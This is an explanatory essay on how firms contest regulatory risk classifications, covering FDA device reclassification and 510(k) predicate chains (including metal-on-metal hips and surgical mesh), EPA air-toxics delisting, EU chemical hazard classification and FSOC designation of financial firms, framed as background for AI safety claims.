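# How firms contest risk classifications, what evidence regulators accept, and what this means for AI safety claims

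## What a risk classification is and how a firm can contest it

A risk classification is a category that a regulator assigns to a product, substance or firm to determine which duties apply to it. Regulators classify medical devices by the controls needed to keep them safe, chemicals by the harm they can do, and large financial companies by the damage their failure could cause to others. The European Union now classifies general-purpose AI models similarly. Firms can contest their classifications, and over several decades they have done so with clinical trials, exposure estimates, loss models, redesigned products and challenges to the regulator's evidence.

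Firms usually contest a risk classification by filing a reclassification petition, a formal request to move something to another risk class, usually a lower one. A US manufacturer that wants its type of medical device in a lower class writes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specifies the device type, states the change it wants and justifies it. FDA's *Reclassification Petitions for Medical Devices*, a statement to the White House budget office about the paperwork the agency requires, estimated that FDA would receive six such petitions a year and that each would take 497 hours, or about $35,000 of a scientist's time. That estimate cannot include running the clinical trials that typically supply the main data. FDA charges no fee, offers no confidentiality and puts the petition on public display. It bases its decision primarily on what the petition contains.

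### Hazard, risk and the burdens of proof

Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, while risk also depends on exposure and likelihood. A solvent that damages the liver in large doses is always a hazard, but it poses little risk to a neighbour who breathes a trace of it. Firms often concede the hazard but dispute the risk. That argument can succeed only if the legal test is based on risk.

The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a question. Anyone who petitions the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take a chemical off its list of toxic air pollutants carries this burden, because the petition must include adequate data. The burden of persuasion lies on the party that loses if the evidence leaves the question undecided. The maker of a new kind of implant carries this burden when it petitions FDA to move the implant out of the highest class, because FDA must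 deny the petition unless it determines that the highest class is unnecessary. If the evidence is inconclusive, the implant stays in that class.

The burden of justifying a classification and the burden of supplying the evidence can fall on different parties. In the United States, the council that designates risky financial companies has to make a finding against a firm before it can act, but it can order the firm to hand over the reports it will base that finding on.

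A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker accepts a claim. In US device law, the standard is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is well short of certainty. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that legally follows from a simple fact unless the firm disproves the conclusion. The EU's AI Act bases one on the amount of computation used to train a model, and US law treats new medical devices in much the same way.

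### Medical devices

Congress set up three classes of medical devices in 1976 and widened Class II in 1990. Class I devices need only general controls, which are the rules on registration, records, misbranding and adulteration that apply to all devices. Class II devices also need special controls, which are device-specific requirements such as performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), which means FDA must approve the device before the maker can sell it.

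The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* puts a device in class III if it meets two conditions. First, FDA lacks the information to determine that general or special controls would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Second, the device supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury". If FDA lacks the same information about a device that does not meet the second condition, the device goes into class I. A firm can therefore move a device out of class III by giving FDA enough information to determine that the controls are sufficient, even if the second condition still holds.

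FDA's *Reclassification* page, which lists every device type that its device centre has moved to a different class since 2013, supports this. In 2016, FDA lowered the class of external pacemaker pulse generators and of the circuits that take over from failing hearts and lungs for long periods. Both can cause harm, but FDA had concluded that it knew which controls would suffice. In 2021, it raised the class of blood lancets, the small blades used to prick a finger.

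Device types that were not on the market before 28 May 1976 start in class III automatically, "regardless of the risks they pose", in FDA's words. One way for a maker to seek a lower class is to file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. If no suitable predicate exists, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks FDA to classify the device afresh. A maker that recommends class II in such a request must draft the special controls and explain how they provide the assurance the statute requires. FDA has 120 days to decide, and it may decline the request if it finds that the device is not of low to moderate risk. If FDA grants the request, the device becomes a predicate for later ones.

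Section 513(f)(3) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides a slower path for the same automatic class III devices. The manufacturer or importer petitions FDA, which has 30 days to point out deficiencies that would prevent a decision. FDA may refer the petition to a panel of outside experts, and must grant or deny it within 210 days of filing. On this path, the rule that a tie goes against the petitioner applies to implants and to devices that support or sustain life.

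Section 513(e) covers most other classified devices. Any interested person may petition to move a device to a higher or lower class, but only on the basis of new information. Before changing the class, FDA must publish a proposed order, convene an expert panel and consider public comments. The proposed order must summarise the "valid scientific evidence", which means the kinds of study and documented experience that device law allows as support for a classification. To move a device from class III to class II, that evidence must show that general and special controls together are sufficient, and to move it from class II to class III, the evidence must show that they are not.

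FDA's stated policy is to favor the lower class. In the final rule *Medical Device Classification Procedures*, FDA (2018) committed to "the lowest regulatory class consistent with the public health" and with the statute. Under device law, FDA also weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury, so a petitioner may argue that the benefit justifies a real danger. A company trying to get a chemical off the air-toxics list cannot make that argument.

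### Chemicals

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act is based on a list of hazardous air pollutants that Congress wrote in 1990. Delisting means removing a substance, or a category of plants that emit it, from such a list. Any person may petition EPA to add or delete a substance. Under section 112(b)(3), the petition must include "a showing by the petitioner" that there is adequate data on the pollutant or other adequate evidence. EPA has 18 months to grant or deny the petition with published reasons, and may not deny it solely because the agency lacks resources or time.

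To delete a substance, EPA needs enough data to determine that it "may not reasonably be anticipated to cause any adverse effects" on people or the environment. The word "any" makes this test demanding, but the test concerns the effects of emissions, of concentrations in the surrounding air, and of build-up in living things or on the ground. Because exposure matters, a petitioner can concede that a chemical is toxic and still succeed by showing that nobody takes in enough of it to be harmed.

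A petitioner who wants a substance added to the list must show that it is known to cause adverse effects or may reasonably be anticipated to cause them. A chemical with little data may meet neither this test nor the one for removal, in which case it stays where Congress left it in 1990, on or off the list. Two equally little-studied chemicals can therefore be treated in opposite ways for decades. EPA may use its other powers to gather the missing data, but section 112(b)(3) does not require it to.

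A separate provision lets EPA delist a whole category of plants. For pollutants that may cause cancer, Congress allows this only if no plant in the category emits enough to give the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. EPA has a year to decide a petition to delist a category.

The European Union classifies chemicals by their intrinsic properties. Under its 2008 regulation on classification, labelling and packaging, a harmonised classification is an EU-wide decision that a substance has a given hazard, such as the capacity to cause cancer. A firm with new data on a substance that already has a harmonised classification takes a proposal to a national authority. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee then gives an opinion, and the European Commission decides. Proof that people are exposed to only tiny amounts of a substance does not show that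 its classification is wrong, so the same exposure study could get a substance delisted in the United States and count for almost nothing in the EU.

### Financial companies

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision. It does this by designating the firm, which means deciding that the firm falls in a high-risk category. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), the Council may designate a firm if its financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Council must consider the firm's borrowing, its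 links to other large firms, its reliance on short-term funding and other listed factors.

The firm starts outside the category and the Council has to put it in, so the process does not begin with a petition from the firm. The Council sends written notice with its reasons, and the firm has 30 days to ask for a hearing. The firm may submit written material, and the Council decides whether to hear oral testimony. If the Council goes ahead, the firm has another 30 days to sue in a federal district court, where the judge may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". That standard concerns the quality of the Council's reasoning, so a firm can win without proving that it is safe.

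The Council can designate a firm only by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. It must re-evaluate each designation at least once a year, and it needs the same two-thirds vote to release a firm. An evenly split Council can therefore neither designate a firm nor release one, so once a firm is designated, the burden of persuasion shifts to those who want it released.

The statute doesn't define "threat", and successive Councils have defined it differently. Guidance from 2019 required damage to the financial system sufficient to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". It also committed the Council to estimate how likely the firm was to get into distress, and to designate it only if the benefits justified the costs. In 2023 the Council dropped both commitments and lowered the threshold to events that could "substantially impair" the system's ability to support economic activity.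 FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), proposed in March of that year, would restore the 2019 threshold and both commitments. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) noted that the likelihood and cost-benefit steps are consistent with a district court's opinion in a suit by the insurer MetLife.

This is the same dispute over hazard and risk. The 2023 approach focused on what would happen if a firm failed, while the other two also consider how likely the failure is. Even so, under the 2026 text the Council would not have to find that distress is reasonably likely. One new feature for a firm under review is that the Council would identify steps that could remove the threat. The Council generally expects the firm or its regulators to address material risks within 180 days.

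The proposal was still unfinished on 15 July, when the Council heard a summary of public comments. It would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance", according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the 29 September meeting, mentions votes on a budget and on minutes but none on the guidance.

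The Council did not use this power while the 2019 guidance was in force, or for at least the first months after new guidance replaced it in 2023. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by government auditors at CIGFO, found that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation.

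### The systems compared

| System | Who may start | Who must bring evidence | Legal test | While the case is pending | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | FDA; any interested person for most classified types; the maker or importer for a type in automatic class III | The petitioner, or FDA when it acts on its own initiative | Controls give "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness" | The existing class applies | A federal court of appeals |
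| US air toxics | EPA or any person | The petitioner, or EPA when it acts on its own initiative | "may not reasonably be anticipated to cause any adverse effects" | The substance stays listed | The federal court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
| EU harmonised hazard classification | National authorities; a firm with new data goes through one of them | Whoever makes the proposal | The substance meets the regulation's criteria for a hazard | The existing classification applies | The EU courts |
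| US designation of non-bank financial firms | The Council | The Council, though it can demand data from the firm | "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States" | The firm stays undesignated until the final vote, and designated after it until the Council or a court rescinds | A federal district court, on "arbitrary and capricious" grounds only |

In all four systems, a firm's existing status stays in place during a dispute. Delay therefore hurts the maker of a new device, who cannot sell it without approval in the meantime, and helps a financial firm that the Council has not yet designated. The financial statute partly remedies this by letting the Council skip the notice and hearing in an emergency, by the same two-thirds vote.

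### What a lower class is worth

Device makers usually seek reclassification to get a cheaper route to market. Once FDA moves a device type from class III to class II, a company can sell its version after a 510(k) comparison with an existing device, without a full premarket approval (PMA) application. According to FDA's paperwork statement, most petitions concern class III types, and their purpose is "to avoid the need for PMA".

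Delisting a chemical benefits every plant that emits it. A plant is a "major source" if it emits at least 10 tons a year of any one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. EPA must set emission standards for major sources, and the standards for existing ones must generally be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. A factory that emits 12 tons a year of one listed solvent, and no other listed pollutant, stops being subject to these standards as soon as EPA delists the solvent.

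A financial firm that escapes designation avoids Federal Reserve examination, liquidity and risk-management requirements, and possibly a higher cost of capital. The Council counts all of these as costs in its 2026 proposal. The firm also avoids a competitive disadvantage, since designation applies to one named company without changing the rules for its competitors. The Council gave such "competitive distortions" as a reason for regulating activities before individual firms.

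Device law allows petitions to raise or lower a device's class, but FDA reports that they mainly serve manufacturers seeking a lower one. One reason is that new device types start in the highest class and can only move down from there. Another large part of the reason is that the manufacturer directly bears the cost of a high class. The people who would gain from a stricter class are mostly patients, who each have a small stake and lack the 497 hours a petition takes. Ten of the 43 reclassifications on FDA's list for 2013 to 2025 were to a higher class, including those of surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse and internal surgical staplers. The list does not record who initiated each one.

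Companies' incentives may help explain why petitions are so few despite their potential benefits. FDA reclassifies device types rather than individual devices, according to its *Reclassification* guidance, so a company that pays for a successful petition also makes it easier for rivals to enter the market. A company that already holds a premarket approval has a reason to keep the device type in class III, because every later entrant must then repeat the work. That company may also hold the best evidence for reclassification. According to FDA's paperwork statement, the data in an approval application can't be used for reclassification unless the applicant agrees to make them public, although another provision of the Act lets FDA use them six years after approval.

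Petitions also do not look easy to win. At the forecast rate of six a year, there would have been 78 over the thirteen years of FDA's list, which contains 33 downward moves. Even if every one of those moves had begun with a petition, fewer than half of the petitions would have succeeded. This is only a rough upper limit on the success rate, because the number of petitions is based on a forecast and FDA started some of the moves itself.

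### The public record

These disputes leave a record of what evidence regulators accept, which is hard to find elsewhere. In a petition, a company has to name the class it wants, meet a fixed legal test and submit data that competitors and critics can read, whereas it can advertise a product as safe without saying what would count against the claim. EPA publishes written reasons whether it grants or denies a petition. FDA summarises the science behind a proposed change, takes comments on it and, when it approves a petition for a new device type, must give a full statement of its reasons with supporting data. A refusal can be as informative as an approval because it shows where the evidence fell short.

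Finance is the exception because outsiders can read the Council's argument but seldom the firm's, unless the firm goes to court. The U.S. Code's *Council authority* requires the Council to keep firms' submissions confidential. The Council must account to the public through an annual report to Congress that includes the basis for each designation. The 2026 proposal would make more of the exchange private, because the Council expects much of its early work on identifying risks to be "informal and nonpublic in nature".

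## Evidence that a product resembles one already accepted

Resemblance is usually the cheapest evidence of low risk for a firm to produce. The firm shows that its product is like one the regulator already accepts, and asks for the same treatment. Chemical companies compare their products with related substances, and AI developers compare new models with earlier ones, but the practice is most developed in US medical device law. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 28,246 devices that FDA cleared through the 510(k) route between 2008 and 2017, and 310 that it approved through full premarket applications.

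### How the comparison works

The maker of a new device first chooses a predicate, which can be a rival's product or an earlier model of its own. It then shows that the two devices have the same intended use and compares their technology, including materials and design. If the technology is the same, FDA finds the new device substantially equivalent. If it differs, the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

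Firms seldom need a trial in patients to show this resemblance. Hines, Lurie and colleagues reported in *Left to Their Own Devices* (2010) that only 10 to 15 percent of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data, and that 14 percent of cleared devices differed in technology from their predicates. Most submissions relied on performance measurements, such as the force needed to tear a material.

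A successful comparison shows that the new device is roughly as safe as the older one, called the predicate. FDA does not reopen the question of whether the predicate is safe in a 510(k) review. If doctors have used the predicate for years with good results, that record is also evidence for the new device, but if nobody has studied the predicate, no such evidence exists.

Whether a product resembles one already accepted also depends partly on what counts as the same use. ReGen, a US company, designed a collagen scaffold called Menaflex to replace damaged cartilage in the knee. FDA initially told the company that the scaffold belonged in class III, so ReGen ran a two-year randomised trial to support a premarket application. The trial found no benefit on any of its three main clinical measures. ReGen then filed a 510(k) claiming that the scaffold was a surgical mesh, like those used to repair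 hernias. FDA rejected this claim twice and accepted it in December 2008, although one of its reviewers had pointed out that none of the predicates went into a weight-bearing joint.

ReGen had urged FDA's outside advisers to consider how the device functioned as a mesh, "and not the ultimate clinical outcome". That was a reasonable argument under the legal test for a 510(k). By switching to a comparison, the company made the most informative evidence about its device, a failed trial, largely irrelevant. In 2009, FDA criticised its own handling of the case and described intense pressure from ReGen and its supporters in Congress. Hines and his co-authors worked for the advocacy group Public Citizen and chose their cases to illustrate weaknesses, so the Menaflex case does not show how often this happens.

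FDA refuses some comparisons. Neuronetics compared its magnetic brain stimulator for depression with electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure, but it offered no study comparing them directly. Its trial against a sham treatment found a difference of 1.7 points on a 60-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance. FDA ruled that the devices were not substantially equivalent. The stimulator still reached the market through the De Novo route, which was then open only to devices that had failed a 510(k).

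### Chains of predicates

When each device is accepted because it resembles an earlier one, the latest may have little in common with the first. In 2008 FDA cleared a test that helps identify where in the body a tumour began. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, whose own predicate was a system for detecting illegal drugs. Hines and colleagues point out that the link between the drug test and the cancer test was that both used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

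In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) measured such chains for surgical mesh, which surgeons implant to support weak tissue. They took all 77 meshes that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 and used FDA's records to trace each mesh's predicates, then the predicates of those, and so on. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 devices in its ancestry, spread over about seven generations. Of the 400 distinct predicates they found, 97 percent descended from six meshes on sale before 1976. One of the six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

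Little public evidence supported the most influential ancestors, the eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two predated the 1976 law, and six had no summary in FDA's database. The summaries for the other three mentioned bench tests but contained no clinical data.

Manufacturers had recalled three of the 400 predicates because flaws in design or material had caused serious and irreversible harm. Twelve of the 74 new meshes with a traceable ancestry, or 16 percent, descended from at least one of those three. That figure measures possible exposure, because Zargar and Carr did not establish that any of the twelve had the same flaw, and a later manufacturer may have designed it out.

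The problem is hard to avoid because a company can cite a predicate in good faith before its faults are known. The new meshes cited predicates that had entered the market only 4.5 years earlier on average, and the three faulty meshes were on sale for three to five years before they were recalled.

Mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which organs such as the bladder slip out of place, reached patients through the same route. A large rise in reports of harm then in effect supplied the safety evidence that the comparisons lacked. In 2014, FDA began moving the two groups of mesh meant for this repair, out of 37 groups of surgical mesh, from class II to class III, and it finished in 2016. Manufacturers then had to apply for premarket approval, even for mesh already on sale.

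### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. FDA found manufacturers' clinical and laboratory evidence too weak to justify moving these implants to a lower risk class, but in the same years it kept clearing individual hips on evidence that they resembled devices already accepted.

A transitional rule let class III device types that predated the 1976 law use the 510(k) route until FDA issued an order requiring premarket approval. Metal-on-metal hips qualified because some were on sale before 1976. An expert panel advised in 1982 that a performance standard could make them safe enough, but FDA disagreed and put them in class III in 1987. FDA gave notice in 1989 that it intended to start the process of requiring premarket approval for these hips, but did not issue the order until 2016.

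In September 2000 the Orthopedic Surgical Manufacturers Association (OSMA), a trade group, petitioned FDA to move metal hips to class II. An expert panel voted five to two against the change in August 2001, and FDA denied the petition in September 2002. FDA's *Orthopedic Devices; Denial of Request for Change in Classification of Hip Joint* (2002) gives the reasons. The manufacturers had lost track of too many patients and had not followed the rest for long enough. They had not validated their wear simulators or tested the hips adequately at extreme angles, under heavy loads and in stop-start motion. These hips also shed much smaller particles than other hips, and nobody knew what those particles did in the body.

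New metal hips still reached the market after the denial. In December 2004, FDA cleared one made by Biomet. The summary with the clearance letter from FDA (2004) describes the hip's technology as similar or identical to that of the predicates, and lists "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing.

OSMA petitioned again in September 2005 and tried to fill each gap that FDA had identified. OSMA's *Conclusion* describes data on how long the implants lasted in four clinical studies, two of them considerably longer than those in the first petition. OSMA had also paid two experts to review the effects of metal particles and propose laboratory tests. Its *Basis for Petition* claims that the risks were "not greater than those for metal/polymer" hips. OSMA was still adding material in February 2007, according to FDA's docket index, *Reclassification for Metal/Metal Semiconstrained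 Hip Joint Prostheses*, but the hips stayed in class III.

National joint registries, which record what happens to implants across a whole country, soon contradicted OSMA's claim. Australia's 2010 registry report found that surgeons had replaced or repaired 6.3 percent of metal-on-metal hips within seven years, compared with 4.2 percent of metal-on-plastic ones, as FDA noted in the Federal Register (2013). Some models did far worse, and *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) cites one type that failed in nearly half of patients within six years. More than 500,000 Americans had received metal-on-metal hips, most of them between 2003 and 2010, after FDA had denied the first petition for lack of evidence.

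One of the failures was DePuy's ASR XL hip implant. FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later the Australian registry reported that it needed repeat surgery at a high rate. DePuy recalled it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and then worldwide in 2010. By then the registry for England and Wales had found that about 13 percent needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traced the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices, going back more than five decades.

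Better bench tests might not have prevented this. In its 2013 notice, FDA wrote that existing laboratory methods could underestimate the wear on metal hips in patients by a factor of ten. Two hips with similar results on a wear simulator could therefore be equally dangerous, or could differ in ways the simulator did not detect.

The final order, FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016), gave manufacturers until 18 May of that year to file a premarket application or stop selling. FDA's decision to deny the first petition now looks sound, because the gaps it identified in 2002 turned out to matter. Those gaps prevented a change of class but not sales, because a company filing a 510(k) had the easier task of showing that its device resembled one already accepted.

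### What recall rates show

Researchers have tried to judge the 510(k) route more generally by counting recalls. FDA grades recalls in the opposite order to devices, so class I recalls are the most serious. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined 113 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 80 of them (71 percent) involved devices cleared through a 510(k), according to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012).

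The 71 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many devices took each route. In the 2008 to 2017 sample, 99 percent of devices came through a 510(k). If the proportions were at all similar in the earlier period, the route's share of serious recalls was smaller than its share of devices. Dubin and colleagues dealt with this problem by following every device in their sample until the end of 2019 and measuring the time to its first recall.

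| Outcome | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the rate of first recalls and 7.3 times the rate of first class I recalls of devices cleared by comparison with an existing one. But devices that need premarket approval, such as implantable pacemakers, are more dangerous to begin with, and FDA more often requires further studies of them after approval, which makes faults easier to find. The recall rates therefore don't show that comparisons are better evidence than clinical trials. A fair test would need similar devices that had taken different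 routes, and the law mostly assigns different kinds of device to each route.

Recall rates also vary widely within the 510(k) route. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) matched 3,194 plastic-surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 against FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 6.2 percent of them, compared with 11.4 percent of all other 510(k) devices. Only 11 of the plastic-surgery devices had a class I recall. Within plastic surgery, the recall rate was 4.1 percent for lasers and similar equipment, 10.8 percent for mesh and related tissue products, and 14.6 percent for implants and fixation devices, although this last group had only 41 devices. Resemblance to an accepted product may be a weaker guide to safety for products that remain in the body, or such products may be riskier however FDA reviews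 them.

Dhawan and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that devices with recalled predicates were more likely to be recalled themselves. This is consistent with faults passing from predicates to later devices, but does not prove it, because some types of device may be hazardous in every version.

A recall count may not reflect the size of a problem. Dhawan and colleagues' examples include recalls of a laser console with a missing danger symbol and a tissue expander associated with a rare lymphoma. Two units of the console were in use, and there were about four million of the expanders, but each recall adds one device to the total. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing and reporting a problem, and FDA acknowledges that its adverse event database may be inaccurate and incomplete.

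The metal hips show how misleading a low recall rate can be. Of the 5,375 orthopaedic devices that FDA cleared through a 510(k) between 2008 and 2017, only six, or about one in 900, had a class I recall, yet orthopaedics produced one of the largest implant failures on record. Some of the metal hips were on sale before 2008 and so fall outside the sample, but FDA cleared the ASR XL during the sample period. A recall is good evidence that something went wrong with a device, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that patients did well.

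### The case for resemblance

Serious recalls are nonetheless rare. A 2010 study that Kramer and colleagues reviewed found that 99.6 percent of 19,873 devices cleared through a 510(k) had no safety-related recall between 2005 and 2009. Even in the later study, fewer than one in a hundred had a class I recall within nine years. Metal hips and prolapse mesh are important exceptions, but most 510(k) devices are much less risky.

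The route is also fast. In the 2006 fiscal year, FDA took an average of 54 days to review a 510(k) and 283 days to review a premarket application. A 510(k) also requires less paperwork. FDA's 2013 estimates for metal hips work out at about 45 hours for a 510(k) and 346 for a premarket application. Neither figure includes a clinical trial, and avoiding the cost of one is likely to be the largest saving.

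Requiring premarket approval for every device would be a major change. Between 2008 and 2017, FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through the 510(k) route and approved 31 a year through premarket approval. If manufacturers had to run a trial for each small improvement, many would leave their devices unchanged, and patients would go on using the older versions.

Premarket approval does not guarantee strong evidence either. Of the 123 studies behind the heart and blood-vessel devices that FDA approved this way from 2000 to 2007, only 27 percent were randomised and 14 percent blinded. A firm that does not compare its device with a predicate may instead submit a small trial with no proper control group, although even a mediocre trial can reveal a high failure rate.

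The risk of lawsuits gives companies that rely on resemblance some reason to test more than FDA demands. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that patients could sue under state law over the design of a device cleared through a 510(k), partly because FDA had not required the device to take any particular form. In 2008 it blocked state-law claims over a device with premarket approval where those claims would have added to federal requirements. A company that relies on resemblance therefore saves money before the sale but keeps more of the legal risk afterwards.

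These arguments did not persuade the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, which recommended in 2011 that the 510(k) process be phased out. FDA has kept the process, and it remains the main route to market. It is easiest to defend for devices whose predicates have a good record and whose likely failures show up in bench tests. The metal hips met neither condition, but a new powered wheelchair plausibly meets both.

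### Read-across for chemicals

Chemical companies make a similar inference, called read-across, when they predict the toxicity of one substance from tests on a similar one. REACH, the EU's law on registering chemicals, requires companies to supply safety data on the substances they make or import. It allows read-across in place of some new tests, which saves money and laboratory animals. The company has to justify the prediction, and the European Chemicals Agency can reject it and require the missing test.

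Structural similarity alone is an unreliable guide to toxicity. Hexane and pentane are solvents that differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms per molecule. Long exposure to hexane damages the nerves, because the body converts it into a toxic six-carbon compound that it cannot make from pentane. The agency therefore requires a company that relies on structural similarity to explain why the two substances should behave alike in the body, and to support that explanation with data.

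Read-across is in some ways a stricter test than a 510(k). It requires test results for the comparison substance, whereas a device's predicate may never have been through a clinical trial. The company must also make its case separately for each toxic effect, because two solvents that irritate the skin equally may not be equally likely to cause cancer.

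## Evidence from a product's record of use

When a product has been on sale for years, a firm can offer its record of use as evidence of low risk. This evidence is more direct than a comparison with other products because it concerns the product itself, and it takes little work to produce because the use has already happened. Its value depends on whether anyone counted the uses and looked for harms.

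### What US device law accepts

FDA can move a device to a lower class only on valid scientific evidence. Under section 860.7 of its regulations, that evidence can come from well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. In each case, qualified experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A firm can therefore rely on a record of use without running a trial.

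Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), isolated case reports, random experience, reports with too little detail for scientific evaluation, and unsubstantiated opinions are not valid scientific evidence, but FDA may still consider them when it looks for devices whose safety is questionable. A surgeon's letter about ten patients who did well would not count as evidence in a petition, while a letter about ten injuries can help FDA identify a questionable device. This asymmetry is reasonable because ten good results are likely even with a device that injures one patient in fifty, but ten injuries in one surgeon's practice would be surprising if the device were safe.

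A petition about a device type that FDA has already classified also needs "new information". FDA's *Denial of Request for Change in Classification of Impedance Plethysmograph* (2007) explains that this includes data that nobody had presented or developed when FDA made its original decision, and a new evaluation of the old data if medical science has changed or FDA has gained new powers since then.

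Section 860.123, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a petitioner to state the change it wants, explain why it disagrees with the present class, and give its full reasons with supporting data. The petitioner must also submit representative data that it knows to be unfavourable to its case. This duty is useful, but it covers only what the firm knows, so a firm that never looked for injuries has none to disclose. Petitioners once also had to complete a classification questionnaire and a supplemental data sheet, but FDA's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2018) removed both requirements.

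A petition that FDA denied in July 2007 shows how a record of use can fall short as evidence. Life Measurement, a US company, made the BOD POD and, for infants, the PEA POD, chambers that measure body composition from the air a person displaces. It asked FDA to move them from class II to class I. FDA found that all of the company's evidence was anecdotal and that none of it concerned the PEA POD, whose users cannot climb out if something goes wrong. The company had supplied no published safety studies, no information on adverse events and no figures for time of use. Without knowing how much the devices had been used, FDA could not tell whether the absence of reported injuries meant they were safe.

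The company also had to argue for a lower class for its competitors' products, because reclassifying the two chambers would have reclassified every body composition analyser of the same type, including those that pass a current through the body. The same day, FDA denied another petition from a maker of electrodes for recording brain activity, also for lack of sufficient new information.

### Pedicle screws

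Manufacturers of pedicle screws had a much better record to offer. Surgeons drive these screws into the bony stalks at the back of the vertebrae and connect them to hold the spine still while the bones fuse. *The FDA Reclassification of Cervical Pedicle and Lateral Mass Screws* (Sussman, Albayar and colleagues, 2024) traces the screws' regulatory history. In 1984 FDA rejected a claim that a screw system resembled devices already on the market. It was concerned that a misplaced or broken screw could injure the nerves, and the screws went into class III.

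US doctors may use a device for a purpose that FDA has not approved, which is known as off-label use. Surgeons used pedicle screws this way, and by 1992 FDA acknowledged that the screws had become "standard of care" outside approved trials. In February 1993 FDA asked for all the available data. Five medical societies and 25 manufacturers formed a group that ran a nationwide historical cohort study, which used existing records to find out what happened to a defined group of patients.

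An expert panel met in August 1993, before the study was ready. It reviewed trial data and mechanical tests, judged the screws reasonably safe, and asked for more clinical information. In July 1994 the panel considered the cohort study and two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and heard from patients, surgeons and lawyers who were suing the manufacturers. It accepted the screws for spines made unstable by injury, deformity, tumours or slipped vertebrae, but doubted their use for worn discs, for which it found the data unsatisfactory. In 1998 FDA moved screws for the middle and lower spine into class II for some conditions. It kept screws in class III for other conditions, including worn discs, and for any use in the neck.

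Unlike the BOD POD petition, the cohort study gave the panel a known number of patients from which to calculate rates. It was still weaker evidence than a randomised trial because surgeons had chosen who received screws, and patients fit enough for the operation might have done better whatever the surgeon implanted.

The screws for the neck took another 21 years. OSMA, the trade group that petitioned over metal hips, asked FDA in November 2011 to put them in class II. It submitted a review of studies published from 1999 to 2009, and argued that patients with screws had higher fusion rates than patients with the hooks, cables and wires already in class II. In September 2012 an expert panel informally favoured class II, though it was concerned about the lack of long-term data and wanted more data on particular types of screw. FDA then reviewed the literature and adverse-event reports itself.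 Based on these reviews and the panel's advice, it concluded that special controls would be enough, and it put the screws in class II in April 2019. FDA's literature review covered studies only up to July 2012, so almost seven years of further use added little or nothing to the published evidence behind the decision.

OSMA may have succeeded with screws and failed with hips partly because problems with the two implants appear at different times. A badly placed screw can injure a nerve during the operation or soon after, so even a short record will include many of those injuries. A metal hip wears slowly, so a study that loses track of patients after two years misses the most important evidence.

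### Electrical stimulators

The record was less helpful for two kinds of electrical stimulator. One is the non-invasive bone growth stimulator, which applies electrical or similar energy from outside the body to help bones heal. RS Medical, a US company, petitioned in March 2005 to move these devices from class III to class II, and FDA closed the petition in April 2007. They do not appear among the types FDA has moved to a lower class since 2013.

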